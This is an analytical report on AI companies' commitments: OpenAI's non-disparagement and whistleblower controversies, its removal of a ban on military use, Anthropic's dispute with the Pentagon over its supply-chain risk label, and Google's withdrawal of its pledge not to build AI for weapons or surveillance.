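When the LessWrong post appeared, only five people had publicly reported their release. The post suggested that OpenAI might not have written to everyone. The remaining secrecy clause could also explain the low number, since cautious people who had received the email might have thought the clause barred them from saying so.

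OpenAI repeated the promise more formally that July in its reply to the five senators who had asked about the compute pledge. It said it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreements were mutual, NDTV reported. The senators had also asked whether it would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as excluding them from tender offers. OpenAI answered only that it would not cancel vested equity. This addressed the most serious problem but not exclusion from tender offers, which OpenAI had threatened when its threat to cancel equity failed. It had earlier told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which does not rule out treating them differently because of what they say.

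### The call for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously.

The signatories argued that labs know a great deal about the dangers of their models but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Staff could share what they know, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the company that may be causing the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws offer little help because they focus on illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

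They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity;
2. to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

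OpenAI's May reversal had already partly met the first. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who misjudges a risk could reveal secrets for no benefit, and publication cannot be undone. To limit this danger, the signatories accepted that staff should avoid unnecessary disclosures and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. This gives a company that wants to keep its secrets a reason to build such a process.

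Some observers found the group's evidence thin. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. This is a fair criticism of the case against OpenAI, but a weaker criticism of the letter's proposals. People still under confidentiality agreements can't easily publish their best evidence, so the lack of dramatic allegations is only weak evidence that there was nothing to report.

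### The complaint to the SEC

Whistleblowers also complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. An SEC rule prohibits companies from hindering people from reporting possible securities violations to it, including through confidentiality agreements. The whistleblowers' lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024, and the letter reached the press within two weeks. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the lawyers represented "one or more" people, so the number of whistleblowers is unclear.

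KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm, lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff also allegedly had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and waive the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's contracts with non-disclosure terms, have the company notify past and present staff of their rights, fine it for each improper agreement, and direct it to correct its culture of secrecy.

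OpenAI had already changed its exit paperwork, but that would not necessarily have protected it from an SEC penalty. In 2015 the SEC penalised KBR, an engineering contractor, for a confidentiality statement that broke its whistleblower-protection rule, even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million for breaking the same rule.

Senator Grassley (2024), a Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of requests from employees to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigation since 2023. The number of requests would have helped to check the lawyers' claim about consent. No outcome of the SEC complaint is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that the agency did nothing, because it generally keeps investigations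 confidential unless they lead to a case.

### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its cofounders, wrote in 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that even this limited use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, two weeks after Piper's first article.

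According to McCandlish, Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity. The difference matters because someone who refused OpenAI's terms risked losing years of past earnings, while someone who turns down severance loses perhaps a few months' extra pay.

McCandlish was less convincing about secrecy. He said that signatories were free to disclose the agreements and regretted that some had been "unclear on this point". Critics replied that some of the agreements had plainly forbidden disclosure. He then clarified that he did not deny that Anthropic had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and meant only that everyone was now free to mention theirs. Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns, though it would still honour mutual agreements.

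Anthropic has since added a rule to its Responsible Scaling Policy that limits non-disparagement agreements with job candidates and current and former employees. The July 2026 version says the company will not impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from "publicly raising safety concerns". Anthropic may still use non-disparagement clauses for other subjects, but those clauses cannot stop anyone from disclosing that they exist.

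In the same policy, Anthropic promises staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to a board member if the report concerns the official who runs it. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated procedure that also lets employees ask informally about possible violations. These protections go further than OpenAI's promise not to enforce old clauses, but they do not fully meet the right-to-warn proposals, because the guaranteed recipients of reports all work for Anthropic or sit on its board. Anthropic can also revise the policy, although it has promised to record any changes publicly.

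### What the law protects now

Federal protections for AI employees mostly cover reports of lawbreaking. The SEC's rule covers reports of possible securities violations, and a criminal statute allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. Neither offers much protection to employees who speak out about a legal model release they believe is dangerous.

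In May 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety. The bill had probably not become law by August 2026, when the web page of Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) still carried a petition for Congress to pass it.

California gives more protection. Its labour code protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor, and SB 53, a state law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, extends this protection to some dangers that may not involve lawbreaking. A frontier developer may not use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills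 or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can take these reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an ordinary product team would have to rely on the older law. SB 53 also does not protect people who go to a newspaper. If OpenAI used its old agreement today, it could not lawfully stop a safety researcher from warning the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but SB 53 would not prevent it from paying that researcher not to criticise it publicly.

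Leike's complaint about compute would probably fall outside all of these laws. SB 53 protects reports that a developer has broken the law's other requirements, such as following its own published safety framework, but OpenAI made the 20% pledge in an announcement two years before the law existed. Breaking a voluntary pledge is not in itself illegal, and a shortage of chips for long-term research would be hard to present as a specific and substantial danger.

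## OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's public usage policy banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare". OpenAI removed those words that day without announcing the change. In February 2026, it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

This report counts a ban on military use as a commitment because the company is publicly stating which business it will turn down. The ban is part of a usage policy, which strictly binds customers rather than the company.

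### The wording before and after

The Intercept, an American news site, noticed within days that the words were gone and asked outside experts to review the new page. Its article *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* quotes both versions. The last three rows of this table show how each version applies to ways an army might use a language model.

| | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
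|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Don't "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Examples in the policy | "weapons development"; "military and warfare" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Cyber defence | Probably excluded | Allowed |
| Logistics | Probably excluded | Allowed |
| Targeting support | Excluded | Unclear |

The old ban had a small gap because it listed military work as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. A lawyer could have argued that it didn't cover harmless work such as an army's payroll. Most readers interpreted the ban more broadly. The Independent's *OpenAI: ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military* took it to rule out use by the US Defense Department.

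Under the new wording, an army can use a model to find flaws in its own software before attackers do, or to work out how much fuel and how many spare parts each base needs, because neither involves developing or using a weapon. Targeting support is harder to classify. An officer might have a model search thousands of intelligence reports and list buildings that might hold enemy commanders, then decide which to bomb. Whether the policy allows this depends on whether "using a weapon" includes helping to choose its target.

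OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company disallowed any use of its technology to develop weapons or injure others, "including by the military". He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI first said that it had rewritten the page to make it clearer and more readable. Felix said that a principle like "Don't harm others" is broad but easy to grasp, which mattered because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. The goal of clarity may well explain the many other changes to the page, but it does not explain why OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses, which was already clear.

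His second explanation, that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, was more convincing. This work included cyber security tools with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. A fuller statement in Army Technology describes these as tools to protect the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. OpenAI said it was "not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old policy. That concern is fair, because such tools protect hospitals and power stations as well as armies. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive cyber security.

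Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law, while the old one had clearly banned military work. Because much of warfare is lawful, a policy based on legal compliance permits many military uses. Khlaaf expected errors and biases in language models to make military operations less precise and cause more civilian deaths.

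Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the policy's language vague and said it raised questions about enforcement. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought the policy would let OpenAI support military operations as long as the company did not develop weapons "narrowly defined". She considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon is of little use without command systems.

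The critics were right about the wording, but the old ban may have had little effect in practice. The Intercept had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and US military personnel appeared to be using ChatGPT for paperwork already, judging by custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform. Nothing OpenAI sold in January 2024 could fly a drone or fire a missile. The ban would have mattered more later, when the models had improved enough that the Pentagon was eager to use them.

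OpenAI withdrew its ban on military work but kept a narrower one on harm and weapons. The change was silent by Zhu's test for revisions. OpenAI wrote in the page's changelog that it had updated the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. The entry did not mention that the military ban was gone.

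### From cyber security to warfighting

Meta's use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, also prohibited military uses. Meta openly narrowed this ban in November 2024, when it announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta can do little to enforce the rest of the ban because it cannot see what people do with a model once they have downloaded it.

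On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons company, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI presented the work as defensive, meant to protect American troops from attack. Shooting down an unmanned drone injures nobody directly, so the partnership arguably complies with a rule against harming others. It is harder to reconcile with a rule against developing or using weapons, and the old ban on military work would have prohibited it.

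The Defense Department announced its first large contract with OpenAI in June 2025, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and xAI soon received agreements with the same ceiling. The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) dates the original signing of all four deals to July. It reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with intended applications ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

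Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the papers showed engineers working closely with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contracts show close cooperation, but a prototype agreement covering many uses does not prove that OpenAI's models chose targets.

OpenAI's military business kept growing in 2026. The Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work at the end of August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI helped NATO operators build and deploy AI agents in an exercise and gave the alliance access to its most advanced cyber security AI. The NATO work is close to what OpenAI had described in January 2024, but the warfighting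 prototypes go well beyond it.

### The limits in OpenAI's 2026 agreement

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to put its models on the classified networks of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", which bar the department from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

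The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than the red line on weapons. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause does not forbid this use when none of them requires it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. But in the published extract, only the directive on testing autonomous systems carries the date of a particular version.

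OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of their safeguards, and has security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement does not cover. This argument is reasonable for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its signal. But keeping models in the cloud does little to restrict targeting support, because a model in a data centre can still suggest targets for a person to approve, and none of the red lines prohibits this.

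The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law, which left open what constrained monitoring might include. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and specified that the ban covered personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. These additions improve the clause, although "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the government calls accidental.

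*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes another version of OpenAI's contract, obtained by The Intercept, that asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom turns down the military's requests. OpenAI told Biddle that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, said to disregard the confirmation. Until the government produces a signed copy, it is hard to know whether the final contract included the phrase.

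### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic was more open to military customers than its later dispute might suggest. In 2024 the Defense Department began using its model, Claude, in connection with military operations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

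According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic thought AI had made things possible that existing law was never written to address.

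Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had not raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would treat Claude as a danger to national security and declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, the department might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide it without restrictions.

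Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day. OpenAI said it had told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation, and had asked for all labs to get the same terms.

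OpenAI argued that its red lines were easier to enforce than Anthropic's, and the argument has some merit. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor technically block prohibited uses. But Anthropic's contract would have ruled out both uses even where they were lawful, while OpenAI's published weapons clause does not rule out lawful use. In a leaked memo to staff that the court describes, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

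The government also had more specific complaints. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. A commander might reasonably worry about having to call a supplier during a war. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. However, Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

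### Two courts and two laws

Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the department sent Anthropic two letters under different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. Its supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google, who submitted a brief in their personal capacities.

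On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system, and Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government's own conduct counted against it, because Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letters, saying "I think we are very close here", and officials later held talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, its newer model. Lin accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but ruled that it could not impose such broad penalties without a legal basis. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports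 that she barred the government from enforcing them.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader statute, passed in 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

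Both courts considered whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. In the California case, the company showed, without contradiction, that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the department had it. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the department would need new versions, and that Anthropic could shape how they behaved because it would train them. Every company that trains models has this ability. The department tests each version before using it, although it is far from certain that testing would find everything a developer had put in.

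The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge thought it wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. majority thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and would not have objected to the company's support for AI regulation alone. There is some evidence for both views. The ultimatum was about the contract, but in his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press.

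Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, would have required deliberate subversion or deceit. She did not think the law was meant for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling makes it riskier for any company to write safety limits into a defence contract.

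On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled by mid-November, when Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably take this case. Claude remains excluded from the department's supply chain.

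### Whether OpenAI should have kept the ban

OpenAI's best argument is that the armed forces of democracies need good AI because their adversaries are adopting it. If the most careful labs refuse to help, armies will buy from less careful ones. A complete ban also blocks uses that few people would object to, such as protecting a military hospital's computers.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that an army cannot plan properly if a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Amodei accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argues more narrowly about autonomous weapons that the company that trained a model knows something about where it fails, and may refuse to sell it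 for a job it cannot do reliably. That seems right, though the limit it supports would expire as models improve. It also does not cover the objection to surveillance, which is about what a government should be allowed to do.

These are good reasons for a lab to work with the US military, but weaker reasons for what OpenAI did in January 2024. It removed the explicit ban on military use for every country's military, rather than making an exception for democracies, as Meta did for the United States. It does not offer its services in China or Russia, which limits the practical effect. OpenAI explained the change by citing readability and then, after journalists asked, cyber security, rather than the case for arming democracies.

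Critics said OpenAI dropped a safety rule to win customers, and they were at least partly right. Felix said the goal was partly to have "the ability to have these discussions" about national security work, so the company did change the rule to make room for such clients. The record does not show how much it cared about the revenue. It may have believed the work was good for the world, and the DARPA project is decent evidence that some of it was.

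Anthropic, which took a firmer line, told the D.C. Circuit that the designation might lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. The risk of such losses cannot explain why OpenAI deleted its ban in January 2024, because the government was not threatening anyone then and OpenAI could not have foreseen that it would. But that risk may help explain why a lab negotiating in 2026 would accept "all lawful purposes" and look for its safeguards elsewhere.

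## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance

In February 2025, a year after OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, Google withdrew a similar promise. Its AI Principles had listed four "applications we will not pursue", including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google adopted the list in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a military contract. The list restricted what Google itself would design or deploy, while OpenAI's ban had restricted its customers.

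### Project Maven and the 2018 protest

The US Defense Department launched Project Maven in April 2017 to make more use of machine learning, starting with software that identifies objects in drone footage. Google supplied object-recognition software that its cloud customers could already use, according to 9to5Google. Google said people would review whatever the software flagged, and Global News reports that the company said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Some employees still worried that the military would use the footage to choose targets.

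By 4 April 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive (The Washington Times, 2018). They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". More than 4,600 people eventually signed and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot, though *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) puts the resignations in the dozens.

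Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out four kinds of application:

1. technologies likely to cause "overall harm", although Google could accept a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it;
2. weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury";
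3. technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
4. technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Google added that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

### What the qualifiers allowed

The second item is narrower than the ban on warfare technology that the employees had asked for. It clearly rules out missile guidance software. It probably allows cloud storage for a defence ministry, even if the ministry keeps its target lists there, because the main purpose of storage is not to injure anyone. Maven is a borderline case. The software sorted video, but if officers used the results to decide whom to bomb, it arguably facilitated injury directly.

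The surveillance item is even vaguer, because Google never said which norms it meant. Many governments spy on foreigners, so it is hard to show that a typical intelligence programme violates accepted norms.

Google also said it would consider whether it was offering a general-purpose tool or building something specially for a customer, a distinction that favoured cloud contracts. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not directed at sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence, but *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon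 Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. The contract terms left Google with little power to stop uses that its principles prohibited, though they do not prove that any such use occurred.

Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, credits the principles with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion government contract (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

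### The change of 4 February 2025

Google removed its whole list of prohibited AI uses on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba confirmed the deletion from screenshots of the old page (*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). When they asked Google about it, a spokesperson sent them a blog post the company had published that day.

In Google's post *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote that AI had become as pervasive as mobile phones. They described a global competition for AI leadership and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also said that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

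| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Proceed where benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | Prohibited if the principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Prohibited if it violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
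| International law and human rights | Prohibited if the purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with such principles |

The first row shows that Google was already weighing benefits against risks in 2018. In 2025 it deleted the list of prohibited uses that had limited this weighing, and *Our AI Principles* still had no such list by December 2025.

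If an air force wanted software to make its bombing more accurate, Google would have had to refuse under its old rule, because the software's main purpose is to help injure people. Under the new rule, Google's reviewers can consider whether more accurate bombs would spare enough civilians to justify the risk of errors and misuse. That might lead to a better decision, since a flat prohibition leaves no room to consider those civilians. But the reviewers work for a company that earns money if they say yes, and outsiders can't check their reasoning. Turner argues that only a rule fixed beforehand counts as a principle, because people can otherwise reason their way around it when they face a decision.

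Google withdrew its commitments on weapons and surveillance and narrowed its commitment on international law. Google only partly announced the change by Zhu's test for revisions. Readers of the post would learn that Google had updated its principles and was interested in national security, but not that it had dropped its ban on building weapons.

### Testing the arguments

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, accused Google of breaking its promise. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC said that Google had replaced its old commitments with vague language that could allow military weapons and surveillance. A letter to Google from Senator Markey's office also called the new language vague. The decision angered many Google engineers, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

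Hassabis defended the change ten days later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said Google's values and intent were the same but the world had changed. Many companies now had large language models, so he considered the technology partly "commoditized", and he believed Western democratic values were under threat. He therefore thought Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited and capable".

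Changes in the world since 2018 do not fully justify the deletion. If other companies can supply similar models, Google's refusal does less to keep AI out of weapons, but its help is also less necessary. Hassabis's examples of useful work were defences against cyber and biological attacks. The 2018 principles explicitly allowed cybersecurity work and did not rule out defending people against disease. He also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Google could have kept a ban on those while allowing other military work.

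A second defence, that Google's rivals had no such rule, was only partly true in February 2025. OpenAI still told customers not to develop or use weapons, and Anthropic had its two restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Google kept separate terms of use for its products, but its principles no longer mentioned weapons, which left it with a weaker public position than either competitor.

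Fortune (2025) noted that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is only weak evidence that the new administration caused the change, because OpenAI and Meta had loosened their rules while Joe Biden was president, and WIRED reported in 2021 that Google was returning to Pentagon work. Google also released its annual AI responsibility report and a new version of its safety framework at the same time, a few days before the Paris AI summit, so it may simply have revised several policies together. The change of government probably made it less risky to delete the pledge, but Google seems to have been moving in that direction for years.

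### Google's defence work since 2025

In July 2025 Google signed one of the Pentagon's four AI prototype agreements. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its proposal had been selected to advance. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by reporters and described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Officially, Google cited a lack of resources. In BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, a spokesperson says the company wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective".

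If the ethics review was the real reason for Google's decision, the new process can reject a weapons project without a written ban. Turner, who is otherwise very critical of Google, accepts that the review seems to work on some projects. But Google did not cite ethics as the reason, so the decision does not commit it to refusing similar contests in the future.

On 27 April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the deal gave the Pentagon access to Google's models through an API, which lets customers build the models into their own software. The Pentagon may use them for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, it "should not" use the technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. However, an anonymous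 source told reporters that Google cannot veto how the government uses the technology, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

Lawyers and researchers thought these terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's had no such guarantee. He also read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government use. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its assurances.

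Google said it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies that support national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) supports that description, reporting that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for its classified networks.

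The old weapons rule might not have barred this deal. Gemini, Google's main family of models, is a general-purpose technology, so its principal purpose is not to injure people. But the 2018 text also covered technology whose "implementation" was to cause injury, and Google had said that it was not developing AI for use in weapons. Employees could at least have compared the contract with those commitments.

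Under its new rule, Google promises to judge whether the benefits of its work outweigh the risks, but Turner asks how it can do so without knowing what the Pentagon will use the models for. Google could weigh the contract as a whole, based on what armies usually do with such tools, but it couldn't weigh each use, and some uses are far more dangerous than others.

Turner had proposed a compromise in a 25-page draft. Contracts would rule out autonomous targeting without human control but allow missile defence, and an internal body would review them. He says Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal and that Google signed the contract before they had done so. This is only Turner's side, and the Pentagon might have rejected such terms, as it had rejected Anthropic's.

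### The staff lose, then try a union

About 600 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse the classified deal. They wrote that the only way to guarantee Google would not become associated with serious harms was "to reject any classified workloads", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. One reason was that Google cannot monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, according to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number of signatures later reached about a thousand. Google kept the contract and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

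Several employees then left. A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Turner left the same month, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the deal.

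Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI Principles. Liguori said her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Breese credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff.

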